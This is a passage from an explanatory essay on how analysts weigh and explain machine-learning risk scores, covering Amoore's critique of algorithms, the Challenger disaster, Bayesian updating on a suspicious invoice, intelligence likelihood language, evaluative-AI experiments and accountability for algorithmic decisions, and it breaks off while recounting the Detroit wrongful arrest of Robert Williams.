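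Amoore calls the computations "infinitely malleable" because a small change in the weights changes the output. The interviews are good evidence that people adjust these models by trial and error, but weaker evidence that any particular traveller's score is sensitive to those adjustments. To test this, someone would have to score the same travellers with several tuned versions of a model and count how many crossed the threshold. Amoore reports no such count, and in this example she interviewed designers, not the analysts who receive the scores.

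### What she takes from Haraway and Butler

Donna Haraway, a feminist theorist of science, holds that all knowledge comes from a particular position. As Amoore reads her, observers become objective by making their position clear and connecting it with other partial views, not by claiming to see everything from no particular position. Amoore concludes that critics can't judge an algorithm from outside, since it may have learned partly from their own data.

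She borrows the philosopher Judith Butler's idea that people can't fully explain themselves. Parts of anyone's history have no definitive story, and Butler treats this as the condition in which ethics begins. For example, an officer explaining why she stopped a traveller may leave out influences she has never noticed. Replacing the model with an officer would therefore not produce a complete account either.

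### The Challenger example

Amoore's main example of recovering lost doubt is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. One of the investigators was the physicist Richard Feynman, who had worked on the atomic bomb and later argued that scientists have a responsibility to leave room for doubt. Amoore tells the story largely from Feynman's books.

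Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the space shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers knew that hot gas sometimes leaked past the rings, and they had seen erosion on them. The evening before Challenger's fatal launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the seals, warned NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. The temperature at launch was 28°F (−2°C). NASA decided that the evidence was incomplete, because leaks and erosion had also occurred at higher temperatures, and left temperature out of the decision. It could rely on a record of 24 earlier flights without a mission failure.

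NASA told the investigating commission that the chance of a mission failing was 1 in 100,000. Feynman replied that at that rate NASA could fly a shuttle every day for 300 years between accidents. He asked people who had worked on different components to write their own estimates on slips of paper, and none of them gave NASA's figure. The seal engineers estimated 1 in 25, and the estimate for the engines was 1 in 200.

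At a public meeting, Feynman also clamped a piece of O-ring, cooled it in iced water, and showed that it had lost its resilience. (Amoore writes that it broke apart, but the remark she quotes from him mentions only resilience.)

Amoore's first conclusion is that the doubt Feynman raised was already present in the marks on the rubber and the engineers' experience, and that NASA lost it when it combined everything into one figure. She also thinks objects can reveal their own limits, as the O-ring did in the iced water. She says Feynman aimed to dramatise that the risk was incalculable, not to correct NASA's number.

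The slips also support a plainer reading, that NASA's number was wrong. If the true risk was 1 in 25 per flight, the chance of 24 flights in a row without a failure was:

(24/25)²⁴ ≈ 38%

The flight record was therefore quite likely even if the seal engineers were right, so it gave NASA no good reason to believe its risk estimate of 1 in 100,000. Amoore's wording doesn't make clear whether the engineers were estimating the risk from the seals alone or from the whole shuttle. But if a failed seal destroys the shuttle, the shuttle can't be safer than its seals, so the engineers' estimates, though rough, corrected NASA's on either reading.

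Amoore makes a stronger case that the correction depended on someone asking the people whose knowledge the total had left out. When Feynman asked why their doubts had gone no further, he heard that officials who didn't know the truth couldn't be accused of lying to Congress.

Amoore writes that he refused to sign the final report because of a late recommendation that praised NASA, and that his findings appeared in an appendix as "personal observations". She connects his speaking up with what the philosopher Michel Foucault called parrhesia, telling the truth at a risk to oneself. An analyst who writes down doubts about a system that her managers have just bought may take a similar risk.

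The method doesn't transfer easily to a neural network, because no engineer knows what one weight out of hundreds of millions does in the way the seal engineers knew their seals. Amoore sees this problem and asks whether computer scientists could write down the chance that their piece of the software will fail. They could for some pieces. For example, whoever assembled the labels could estimate how many are wrong, and whoever set the threshold could estimate how many harmless travellers it flags.

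### The human in the loop

Officials often defend automated systems by saying that a human in the loop reviews the output before anyone acts on it. Amoore calls this person "an impossible figure" who can never meaningfully engage with the doubts inside the calculation. In street policing with facial recognition, for example, the operator decides whether to stop someone but can't see the weights, thresholds and biases that led the system to pick out that face. *Securing with algorithms* (Amoore and Raley, 2017) makes the same point about security analysts, who have no meaningful access to the process that brings a person to their attention.

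Amoore and Raley are right that an analyst can't work through the weights, and the experiment with false "not malicious" verdicts on emails showed how poor a safeguard a reviewer can be. But "never" is too strong, because an analyst can learn that 91% of her alerts are false, or that a case looks nothing like the training data, without inspecting the weights. Both are doubts about the calculation, and she can act on them. Amoore and Raley also write that algorithmic systems are "in fact not inscrutable", which puts them closer to Kroll than the talk of an impossible figure suggests.

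Amoore says explicitly that she does not want to put the human back in the loop. Better error bars wouldn't answer her objection either. If the invoice's 9% became "between 5% and 14%", the analyst would have two numbers from the same process instead of one, and the choices behind them would be no easier to contest.

### What she proposes instead

Amoore wants people to bring doubt back at every stage, from the labels to the output, and to keep expressing doubt when they explain the result. For instance, she imagines learning that a face-matching system can't read a face in 14% of cases because of the lighting. An engineer would use that figure to decide when the system should abstain, but Amoore's purpose is political. She wants to leave room for claims that don't fit any of the model's categories.

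Amoore's later paper, *Machine learning political orders* (2022), argues that when a state uses machine learning to sort visa applications, it leaves no room to challenge the racialised criteria by which it judges people. If a government starts from a target, such as a cap on immigration, and adjusts the model until the output meets it, the government replaces the question of what a border should do with the question of how to weight the inputs.

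An analyst who records her doubts, looks for more evidence and revises her judgement borrows Amoore's idea that a score shouldn't end the inquiry. She departs from Amoore by using probabilities to decide which doubts deserve her time, hoping to settle some of them by checking the order book, and putting her own name to the result. Amoore doesn't think politically important doubts can be settled this way, and she distrusts the idea of a single author who could sign for the decision.

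Part of the difficulty is that Amoore uses "doubt" for several things: a face that a model can't match with confidence, an analyst's suspicion that a model fits its training data too closely, and an open political question. In *Cloud Ethics*, a forum named after her book, Dwyer and O'Grady collected five reviews and a reply from Amoore. One reviewer, Till Straube, admires her use of ambiguity but finds her idea of an algorithm's "embodied" doubt vague, because he can't tell what body she means. The differences between these kinds of doubt matter in practice because more training data might help with the face, and a test on new cases might settle the analyst's suspicion, but neither would settle whether a traveller's nationality should count against her.

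### Whether human opacity excuses machine opacity

Amoore doesn't intend her argument as an excuse, though an agency could easily use it to claim that nobody should expect full explanations from software when officers can't give them either. In her reply in the forum, she describes the failure to give full accounts as an ethical problem common to humans and algorithms. She also calls the public registers of algorithms in Helsinki and Amsterdam important but insufficient.

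Even if every account is partial, the limits of one kind of inquiry don't justify refusing another, because accounts can be partial to different degrees and in different ways. A lawyer can cross-examine an officer, catch her in a contradiction, and ask what would have changed her mind. With a classifier, an inspector can change one fact about the traveller and rerun the case a thousand times, which nobody can do with an officer's decision.

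Some accounts also aren't partial in the way that matters to an analyst. CORELS's short rule list for predicting arrests contains everything its predictions depend on. Amoore could reply that the list leaves out why the designers treated arrests as a measure of crime, and whom the police had chosen to watch. That is a good reply about why the system is as it is, but her argument is much weaker about what the system calculated.

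Her 2022 article also implies that opacity comes in degrees. She writes that with the older rule-based security systems, one could usually find an engineer who had written the suspicious characteristics into the rules. Those rules could be just as racialised. In her example, a computer scientist explained that the characteristics of interest on a Pakistani website were "written into the rules". But a critic who obtained the rules could read that line and object. An agency that replaces such rules with a neural network makes it harder for critics to do this, and should have to justify the change even if neither system is fully transparent.

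### Whether a wrongly stopped person can use a partial account

Suppose an agency tells a traveller that her score passed the threshold, that paying cash for her ticket raised it, and that nobody knows what else did. She proves that she paid by card. The agency answers that the other factors may have been enough. She can't rebut factors that nobody has named, so the agency's admission that it doesn't know them has made its decision harder to challenge.

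A partial account is useful to a person the agency has stopped only if it commits the agency to a claim she can check. After testing the model, the agency could tell her that she would not have been stopped if she had paid by card. This still leaves out most of what the model does, but if her card statement shows that she did pay by card, the agency has to withdraw its reason.

Amoore sets no such condition. The traveller could use her argument to make a different complaint, that the agency shouldn't sort people this way even when it calculates the score correctly. Someone whom officers stop because she accurately matches an unfair pattern needs that complaint, but it is unlikely to get her onto her flight. Emily Gilbert, another reviewer in the forum, likewise finds it unclear how Amoore's approach would address racial and other biases.

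In a review for Society and Space, Erin McElroy asks how anyone would trace an algorithm's many scattered authors and reduce the harm it does. McElroy points to the tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn, who organised and stopped their landlord from installing facial recognition. They did this without a theory of partial accounts, but the case fits Amoore's argument fairly well, because the tenants kept the system out instead of settling for a more accurate one, and Amoore says she wants to support refusals of this kind. However, a traveller alone at an airport desk has far less power to refuse than the tenants had as a group.

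### Whether spreading authorship leaves nobody responsible

Jeffery (2021), in *Louise Amoore, Cloud Ethics*, concludes from Amoore's book that no individual human can be responsible for an algorithm's effects. The algorithm learns from thousands of earlier interactions, various engineers keep updating it, and it incorporates other algorithms with their own creators and data.

*For cloud ethics*, a short paper that defends Amoore's approach, applies it to a hiring tool that Amazon developed in 2014. The tool scored job applicants based on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. It learned to prefer words such as "executed" and "captured", and to mark down applicants who had attended women's colleges. Amazon eventually abandoned the tool. According to the paper, the usual ways of assigning responsibility don't fit such a case, because authorship lies in the encounters between people and the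 algorithm.

Amazon's tool learned a rule against women's colleges without anyone at the company having to write one. Amazon is still responsible for what the tool did, because it chose to train the tool on its old CVs and had the power to stop using it.

Gilbert worries that Amoore, by focusing on opacity and partiality, avoids holding anyone to account for what algorithms do. For example, she argues that armed forces invest in AI partly because of its unruly complexity, so pointing out that complexity won't restrain them. Pip Thornton, also in the forum, wants more attention to the large technology companies that own and profit from these systems.

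In reply, Amoore distinguishes accountability, which she thinks demands a clear-sighted account, from giving partial accounts of how a system came about. She argues that partial accounts give people more places to object, whereas naming one culprit can let everything else continue. She considered Google employees' protest against the company's work on Project Maven, a military AI project, necessary but far from sufficient. The protest did little to stop Google and the US Department of Defense from also funding Dex-Net, a seemingly harmless system that recognises three-dimensional objects.

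This answers anyone who thinks that one culprit is enough, but it doesn't help a traveller who needs to find the one office that can reverse a decision. Additional partial accounts could make her search harder if the supplier blames the agency's threshold, the agency blames the supplier's model, and the officer blames them both. Amoore calls the protest "necessary", so she seems to accept that people should keep ordinary accountability and add to it. Her claim that algorithms can't be accountable "as such" is compatible with this, as long as the people who deploy them can be.

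Jeffery considers the call to politicise the weights Amoore's most ambitious point. In counter-terrorism, different weights could mean more false positives and more civilian deaths, so Amoore wants people to treat the weights as political choices. But people can't debate a number when nobody knows its effect. The threshold and the relative penalty for each kind of mistake are much better subjects for debate, because people can understand what changing them would do.

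Jeffery also says that one of the book's greatest merits is that it never turns to policy or concrete action. That may be a merit in a work of theory, but an analyst has to act while a traveller waits at the desk.

### Explanations as leads

Engineers in network defence have reached a more modest version of the idea. Siva Kumar and colleagues, who built detectors for Microsoft's cloud, accept that alerts will sometimes be wrong and want each one to be explainable, credible and actionable. They think an alert about an unusual program should also give the reason it was unusual, for example that it ran from a temporary folder, or that it came from a browser just after someone had downloaded a PDF.

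They don't require such an explanation to be statistically sound. If features interact, a sound explanation might have to list many of them, which would overload the analyst. They would rather treat explanations as "breadcrumbs" that put her on the right path.

The engineers leave things out to save the analyst's time, whereas Amoore thinks a complete account is impossible. The engineers also judge an explanation by what the analyst finds when she follows it. If an alert lists a temporary folder, she can check what put the program there, and she learns something about the case even if the folder hardly affected the score. A lead can be useful even if it doesn't accurately show how the model reached its decision, but she shouldn't cite it as the reason for that decision unless someone has tested whether it was.

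A bad lead usually wastes a few minutes of a network analyst's time, provided she keeps looking elsewhere. At a border desk, it can get a traveller interrogated, and the officer has no file to run that would show the lead was bad. The engineers' relaxed standard therefore suits the invoice case much better than the traveller's.

Analysts can also use a lead as a justification. Amoore watched the company Recorded Future present a threat-detection system to government departments. The system combines rules with machine learning, and gives each judgement a "human readable motivation" so that someone can authorise action. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest a similar sentence for a suspicious login: "high speed of travel to an unfamiliar location". An analyst uses this sentence as a lead if she phones the employee to check his location, but as a justification if she copies it into the ticket and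 locks the account without finding out whether he went anywhere.

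## Combining the output with other evidence and revising the judgement

An analyst who follows up leads soon has several pieces of evidence besides the score, and they may point in different directions. She can combine them in five steps:

1. State the rival hypotheses, including at least one in which the case is harmless.
2. List the evidence for and against each.
3. Weigh each piece by how much likelier it is under one hypothesis than under another.
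4. Say what is unknown.
5. Name what would change the judgement.

### The invoice in odds

The analyst starts from the 9% chance that the invoice is malicious, which is odds of 0.099. She opens the file in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a file does, and it contacts a server that nobody on her team recognises. Suppose 60% of malicious attachments do this and 3% of harmless ones do. The contact is then 20 times likelier for malicious files, so she multiplies the odds by 20:

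odds = 0.099 × 20 ≈ 1.98

probability = 1.98 / 2.98 ≈ 66%

This is well above the 33% threshold for blocking. But a phone call is cheap, so she holds the invoice and rings the supplier, who confirms that it has just started using a new invoicing tool. If such a confirmation is 10 times likelier for harmless files, she divides the odds by 10:

odds = 1.98 / 10 ≈ 0.198

probability = 0.198 / 1.198 ≈ 17%

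The expected loss from blocking is now higher than from delivering. The chance is still above the 2% at which an investigation is worthwhile, so she should make another quick check if she has one, such as finding out who owns the server.

If the file had contacted nothing, that would also have been evidence. The factor would have been 40/97, and the probability that the file was malicious would have fallen from 9% to about 4%. That result couldn't rule out malware, because 40% of malicious attachments in this example also contact nothing.

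Analysts rarely know such factors exactly, and often don't need to. Any factor above about 5 would have taken the invoice from 9% to over 33%, so the decision is the same whether the factor is 15 or 25. An officer at a border desk may have no past cases from which to estimate a factor, because nobody learns the truth about most travellers. She can still follow the other four steps and say roughly which evidence is strong.

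### Counting the same evidence twice

Using the factor of 20 assumes that the sandbox result adds information the score didn't already reflect. But the classifier might already have used the network behaviour, for instance if the vendor runs files before scoring them. Harmless files that score 0.99 would then contact unknown servers more often than harmless files in general, because that contact is partly why they scored so high.

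She therefore needs to know how often files with the same score behave this way, not how often files in general do. The ten days of mail described earlier included 1,868 alerts at 0.99, of which 168 were malicious and 1,700 harmless. If 90% of those malicious files and 30% of those harmless ones contacted an unknown server, the factor is 3. That leaves 151 malicious files and 510 harmless ones, and the chance for the invoice is:

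151 / (151 + 510) ≈ 23%

With a factor of 3 instead of 20, the sandbox result no longer justifies blocking. After the supplier's confirmation, the chance would be about 3%.

One of the best uses for a partial explanation is to check whether the model's score and a sandbox result rest on the same evidence. If the maintainer removes the network features and the score hardly changes, the analyst can give the sandbox result nearly its full weight. If the score drops sharply, the sandbox result mostly repeats what the analyst already learned from the score.

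The same mistake is easy to make at a border desk, because the officer often reads the record that the model has already scored. She sees that a traveller paid cash for a one-way ticket, finds this suspicious, and becomes more confident that the high score is right. If the model already used these details, she is counting the same evidence twice. She can get new evidence from what the traveller tells her at the desk.

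Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a decision aid that does this arithmetic in logarithms, so that factors add instead of multiplying. They call the logarithm of a factor its weight of evidence. In base 10, the invoice starts at −1.0, gains 1.3 from the sandbox and loses 1.0 to the supplier's call, which leaves −0.7. Their classifier assumes that features are independent within each class, which is false when two pieces of evidence overlap. They also let a person multiply each weight by a number for its importance. A clinician who wants to ignore dense hair in a picture of a skin lesion, for example, can multiply its weight by zero. An analyst could use the same number to correct for overlap. Multiplying the sandbox's weight by 0.37 turns a factor of 20 into a factor of 3.

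Evidence can also count for more in combination. Most harmless invoices that contact an unknown server probably do so because of a billing tool, so the supplier's confirmation may warrant a larger factor after the sandbox test than on its own.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts have a well-known method for the first two steps, called analysis of competing hypotheses. Richards Heuer set it out in a 1999 book that, according to *Review of human decision-making during computer security incident analysis* (2019), became the standard training text for CIA analysts. *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis* (2021) describes how the analyst draws a matrix with hypotheses along one side and evidence along the other. She then looks for evidence that conflicts with each hypothesis, because people are already good at finding support for the one they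 favour.

The method includes asking whether someone planted the evidence to deceive. For the invoice, this suggests a third hypothesis, that an attacker has taken over the supplier's mail account. If the analyst had asked about the new tool by email, the attacker could have answered. Suppose half of all malicious invoices came from accounts like this, and the attackers confirmed the tool as often as honest suppliers do. An emailed confirmation would then be only about twice as likely for harmless files as for malicious ones. It would lower the probability that the invoice is malicious from 66% to 50%, whereas the phone call lowered it to 17%.

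A matrix of conflicts can mislead when one hypothesis is much more common than the others. A score of 0.99 conflicts with the hypothesis that the invoice is harmless, since few harmless files score that high, but not with the hypothesis that it is an attack. On that entry alone, the attack hypothesis has fewer conflicts, even though the probability of an attack is 9%, so the analyst has to account for the base rate herself.

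*Analytic Abduction* (2026) identifies two other gaps in the method. The analyst must judge unaided how hypotheses interact and when she has enough evidence to commit to one. Cost thresholds like the 33% can fill the second gap where people have agreed on the costs.

Tests of the method have been disappointing. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not. Those who used it didn't follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. An analyst can still adopt its habit of writing down rival explanations, but a completed matrix doesn't prove that she has avoided bias.

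### Likelihood and confidence

Once the analyst has a judgement, she has to put it into words that other people will read correctly. American intelligence agencies have a rule for this in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies.) The directive doesn't bind a company's mail team, but a team could borrow it. Analysts must choose from fixed terms for likelihood:

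| Term | Alternative term | Probability | Invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% | |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% | 9% at the start, 17% after the call |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% | 23% if the sandbox result overlaps with the score |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% | |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% | 66% after the sandbox test |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% | |
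| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% | |

The bands are too coarse for the mail desk's decisions. An invoice rated "unlikely" to be malicious may be on either side of the 33% blocking threshold, and "almost no chance" includes cases worth investigating. The account should therefore give the number as well as the term.

Confidence, as ODNI uses the word, is about the basis for the judgement: how much source material there is, how good it is, how sound the reasoning is, and how well the analyst understands the topic. Two analysts might both say that an alert has a 9% chance of being real, one because she has counted 1,868 similar alerts and the other because it is his first week and 9% feels about right. The likelihoods are equal, but a single new finding should move his estimate much more than hers. (Software vendors often call a classifier's score its "confidence". In ODNI's terms,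 that is a claim about likelihood.)

ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" could mean that an attack almost certainly won't happen, or that the evidence for a 30% chance is strong.

Keeping likelihood and confidence in separate sentences has not ended the confusion between them. A National Intelligence University paper, released in 2024 with an information cut-off of April 2019, points out that the factors that matter for one also matter for the other. In its invented examples, an analyst can sensibly say with moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", but not call the invasion "almost certain" with low confidence, because poor evidence does not justify near-certainty. The paper also reports that agencies disagree about what the confidence levels mean and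 that most products seem to default to "moderate". It discusses whether the agencies should improve the levels, replace them or leave them alone.

An analyst can avoid much of this by explaining what her confidence level is based on and how much the estimate might change. Writing that the estimate "would be 23% if the classifier had already used the network behaviour" is more useful to a reader than writing "moderate confidence".

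### The written account

Here is what the analyst might write about the invoice, first after the sandbox test and then after the phone call.

| | Version 1, 10:40 | Version 2, 11:25 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Likely malicious (about 66%). | Very unlikely to be malicious (about 17%, down from 66%). |
| Evidence for an attack | Classifier score of 0.99, which means about 9% in our mail. The file contacted an unknown server in the sandbox. | No change. |
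| Evidence against | None found yet. The 9% already allows for how rare attacks are. | The supplier confirmed a new invoicing tool by phone, on the number in our records. |
| Confidence and unknowns | Low. We don't know who owns the server, or whether the classifier already used the network behaviour. If it did, the figure is about 23%. | Moderate. The same two things are unknown. If the classifier did use the behaviour, the figure is about 3%. |
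| What would change this | The supplier explains the contact, or the server turns out to be a known attack site. | The server doesn't belong to the maker of the tool, or the bank details have changed. |
| Action | Hold the invoice and phone the supplier. | Ask the supplier which server the tool uses, then release or block. |

The analyst keeps her 10:40 note when she writes the second version. ODNI requires analysts to explain how a judgement differs from what they published before, and how new information or different reasoning led to the change. If she overwrote the note, a colleague who had blocked the supplier's other invoices because of it might never learn that the reason for blocking them no longer held. He also couldn't tell whether the figure fell because of new evidence or because someone found a mistake in the old calculation.

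Both versions are partial accounts, but someone else can check the claims in them, such as the phone call and the server's address.

It is best for analysts to write the line about what would change the judgement before the next piece of evidence arrives. If they wait, it is tempting to dismiss a surprising result.

### Systems that offer evidence and no verdict

Most decision aids give a recommendation and then explain it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that this approach supports only one option and amounts to persuasion. His alternative, evaluative AI, filters out unlikely hypotheses, lets the person choose which of the rest to examine, and shows the evidence for and against each, without necessarily recommending one.

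His example is a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses. The prototype screen highlights three of them. When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the screen lists the location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis, and the asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against it.

Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, which supports looking for evidence against a favoured idea. Trainees who fixed on one explanation did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Trainees who quickly settled on an explanation and then tried to refute it made the best decisions.

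He also accepts that people who ignore recommendations might ignore evidence too, and that recommendations may be better when there are many decisions to make. The mail desk, with 1,094 alerts a day, seems to be such a case. Evaluative AI looks better suited to the few alerts that reach a second analyst, or to a border desk.

Experiments with the idea have had mixed results, and all those below used members of the public. Le and colleagues asked 302 people whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Some saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it, some saw only that evidence, and some saw the evidence for and against all three prices. Over-reliance and under-reliance here depend only on whether a person's answer matched the model's, even for people who didn't see the prediction. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probabilities people gave and the truth,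 so lower is better.

| What people saw | Brier score | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 0.29 | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 0.30 | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence on all three prices | 0.27 | 53% | 24% |

Evidence on all three prices gave the best Brier score and took no longer. But the researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which makes over-reliance unusually harmful. If the rates in the table held for a more accurate model, evidence on all three prices would cause more reliance errors than it prevented once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. The design also can't protect people from misleading evidence. For one house whose true price was high, the evidence favoured medium, and everyone who saw that evidence in a follow-up study chose medium.

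*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from letting people open evidence for and against an answer. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated whether strangers earned more than the median income. Those who could open the evidence had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people with no help and 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation, though the differences weren't statistically significant. They also took about ten seconds longer per case than either other group, and only 63% of them opened the evidence in every round.

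Kornowicz's evidence consisted of SHAP values, which a security product might also show. The score already accounts for everything on a screen like this, so an analyst who starts from the 9% shouldn't revise it because of what the screen shows.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked at which mistakes people make instead of how many. Their 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. To separate skill from caution, they used two measures from signal detection theory:

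sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that a person accepts, F is the share of false ones she accepts, and Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who accepts 84% of real themes and 50% of false ones has a sensitivity of 1, and so does someone who accepts 50% of real themes and 16% of false ones. If real and false themes are equally common, both are right 67% of the time. But the first person has a criterion of −0.5 and the second +0.5, so the first needs much less evidence to say yes.

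Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the displays, but people who saw recommendations required less evidence than people with no AI. Those who explored evidence without a recommendation required about as much as people with no AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per case, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

A lower standard of evidence might suit analysts on a mail desk who are worried about missed attacks, but at a border desk it would mean stopping more travellers needlessly. The problem is that the display changes the standard without anyone choosing to. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their participants were lay people with varying knowledge of the task, so this needs testing with professionals.

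The ContextBuddy experiment also gave participants evidence without a verdict. It is the closest test in network defence, but nearly all its participants were beginners. People may be more willing to look at evidence about the case than at explanations of the model. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 people checked factual claims with an AI's help, and 64% of them opened both source documents for every claim. They still followed 36% of the AI's incorrect advice.

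### Passing uncertainty to the people who decide

The analyst's account often goes to someone who has never seen the classifier. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, studied this for British intelligence in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*. They consulted 30 analysts and officials, then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to an election-security scenario based on the output of a fictitious classifier.

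The officials scrutinised the classifier far more than they would an ordinary intelligence source. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out why. They considered its output a good reason to investigate but not enough for high-stakes action, and wanted confirmation from other sources that people could interpret. Their technical knowledge varied so much that those who knew more dominated the discussion, and one of those who knew less said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

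Hughes and colleagues recommend a layered report, with a plain assessment for everyone and technical details for those who ask. They also suggest that analysts reduce a model's many error rates to two measures, accuracy and historical consistency, and combine these into a single rating of statistical confidence.

A single rating is easy to read, but it can hide the reason for doubt. A model that is usually right but has never seen this type of case might get the same rating as one that is mediocre on every type. The official should ask for more evidence with the first model and perhaps for a different model with the second. The plain assessment should therefore give the main reason for the rating in a sentence, rather than leave it to the annex.

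The officials' demand for corroboration is sensible only if the other source is independent. *To Know What You Do Not Know* (van Gerwen, Constantino et al., 2024) describes how hard this is to check in threat intelligence. When two analysts pass their findings to a third, that analyst often can't see the original sources, sometimes for legal reasons. If two colleagues separately tell a manager that the invoice contacted the unknown server, both may have learned it from the same sandbox run. A manager who treats their reports as two separate tests will multiply the odds by 20 twice instead of once, and get a probability of 98% instead of 66%. The colleagues can prevent this by naming the sandbox run in their accounts, or at least giving its reference number when the details are secret.

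Corrections also have to reach everyone who received the original judgement. Hughes and colleagues warn of anchoring, in which people give too much weight to the first thing they hear. In their example, an early AI-based report predicts an imminent attack, and decision-makers stay alarmed even after human analysts have concluded that the risk is lower. It might help to send officials both versions of a report, with the reason for the change at the top, but the exercise by Hughes and colleagues didn't test this.

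Numbers seem to communicate likelihood better than words. Van Gerwen and colleagues review research in which people interpreted terms such as "likely" differently even when they had definitions. Numbers, with or without words, worked better than words alone for estimating probabilities. In one study they cite, less experienced analysts were overconfident when they used numbers, but numbers were generally associated with more accurate predictions and less risky decisions.

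As early as January 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting with percentages in two of its main product lines, according to an article published by the CIA. The National Intelligence University adds that the agency also used letters to show how much it trusted its sources, and later dropped the scheme.

Much less is known about the uncertainty that language models report about their own answers. In the fact-checking study, people used the AI's answer 63% of the time when it displayed high certainty and 47% when it displayed low certainty, so they paid attention to the display. Whether they were right to do so depends on how closely the displayed certainty matched the AI's actual accuracy. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre that is planning experiments on this, says it is still unclear how analysts use such information or how far it affects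 their reliance on the system. Until there are results, an analyst who passes on a language model's "90% certain" should add how often such answers have been right in her own team's cases, or say that nobody has measured this.

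## Who must answer for the decision, and with what account

Once officers have acted on a score, someone may have to answer for the decision. The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as an actor's duty to explain and justify a decision to a "forum", someone who can question the actor and impose consequences. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper et al., 2022) draws four questions from his definition: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The last question covers what the actor owes the forum.

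Suppose border officers turn a traveller back because of a high risk score. At least four actors have something to answer for:

| Actor | For what | To whom | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Checking the score, weighing other evidence, recording her reasons | Her supervisor | Retraining or discipline |
| Agency that employs her | The threshold, staffing, training and final decision | Courts, oversight bodies, the traveller | A court cancels the decision or awards damages |
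| Developer | The labels, the tests and the model's stated limits | The agency, regulators | A lost contract, damages or a fine |
| State | The law that permits the system, and the remedies against it | Parliament, courts, voters | A court strikes down the law, or parliament changes it |

The mail desk is simpler. If the analyst blocks a genuine invoice, her employer answers to the supplier, mainly under their contract.

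People who must answer for a decision aren't always to blame for it. Cooper and colleagues think that causing harm through faulty action is almost always enough to make someone accountable, but an official may also have to answer because of her position, or because she is the one able to explain the decision. An analyst should answer for what she could have known and changed. A poor check is mostly the agency's fault if it gave her two minutes per case and no error rates, but it is her fault if she ignored a receipt that contradicted the record.

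### How responsibility gets lost

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for ordinary software. In a 2022 paper, she, Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning has made all four harder to overcome.

Nissenbaum called the first barrier "many hands". Different people choose the data, define the task, train the model, select a version and monitor it, and they often build on components from other companies. Suppose the border model has the same error rates and base rate as the mail classifier, so about 91% of its alerts are false. Calculating that figure requires both the supplier's error rates and the agency's estimate of the base rate. But the supplier never sees the agency's estimate, nobody at the agency reads the supplier's test report, and the analyst sees only a score of 0.99. The supplier, the agency and the analyst can each truthfully tell the traveller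 that they did their part as instructed.

The second barrier is the habit of treating errors as unavoidable "bugs". Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. If it performs as promised, its developers can call each missed tumour an expected error, and if it does worse, they can blame a bug, so nobody answers to the patient in either case. The border supplier could likewise point out that the contract allowed a 1% false-alarm rate, but people chose to accept that rate and decided what officers may do to those it affects.

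People also blame the computer. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helps cause the death but intends nothing. Cooper and colleagues add that companies can also scapegoat the human user, as has happened after accidents with Tesla's driver-assistance system. An analyst could easily become this scapegoat, because her name is on a decision she had little means of checking.

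The last barrier is that suppliers own their systems without accepting liability for them. They refuse independent audits, citing trade secrecy, and their licence terms deny responsibility for harm.

Cooper and colleagues suggest audits at each stage of development, so that investigators can trace a harm to the stage that caused it. They also favour strict liability for some harms, which would make whoever is best placed to prevent the harm pay for it, even without proof of fault. This would compensate the traveller and give the supplier a reason to be careful. However, it wouldn't get her an explanation or correct her record, and a supplier that has paid may see no need to find out what went wrong.

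### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his family, for stealing watches from a shop in October 2018. Kashmir Hill reported the case in the New York Times that June. The Michigan State Police had run a still from the shop's security video through a face recognition system, which returned Williams's driving licence photo. They warned in their report that the match was only a lead and not grounds for an arrest.

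Detroit police then put the photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who worked for the shop. She picked Williams, but she had only seen the theft on video. He spent about 30 hours in custody. During questioning he held the still next to his face to show that it was someone else, and by his account a detective said the computer must have got it wrong.

The computer had produced a wrong lead. People turned it into an arrest because several facts never reached someone who could have used them:

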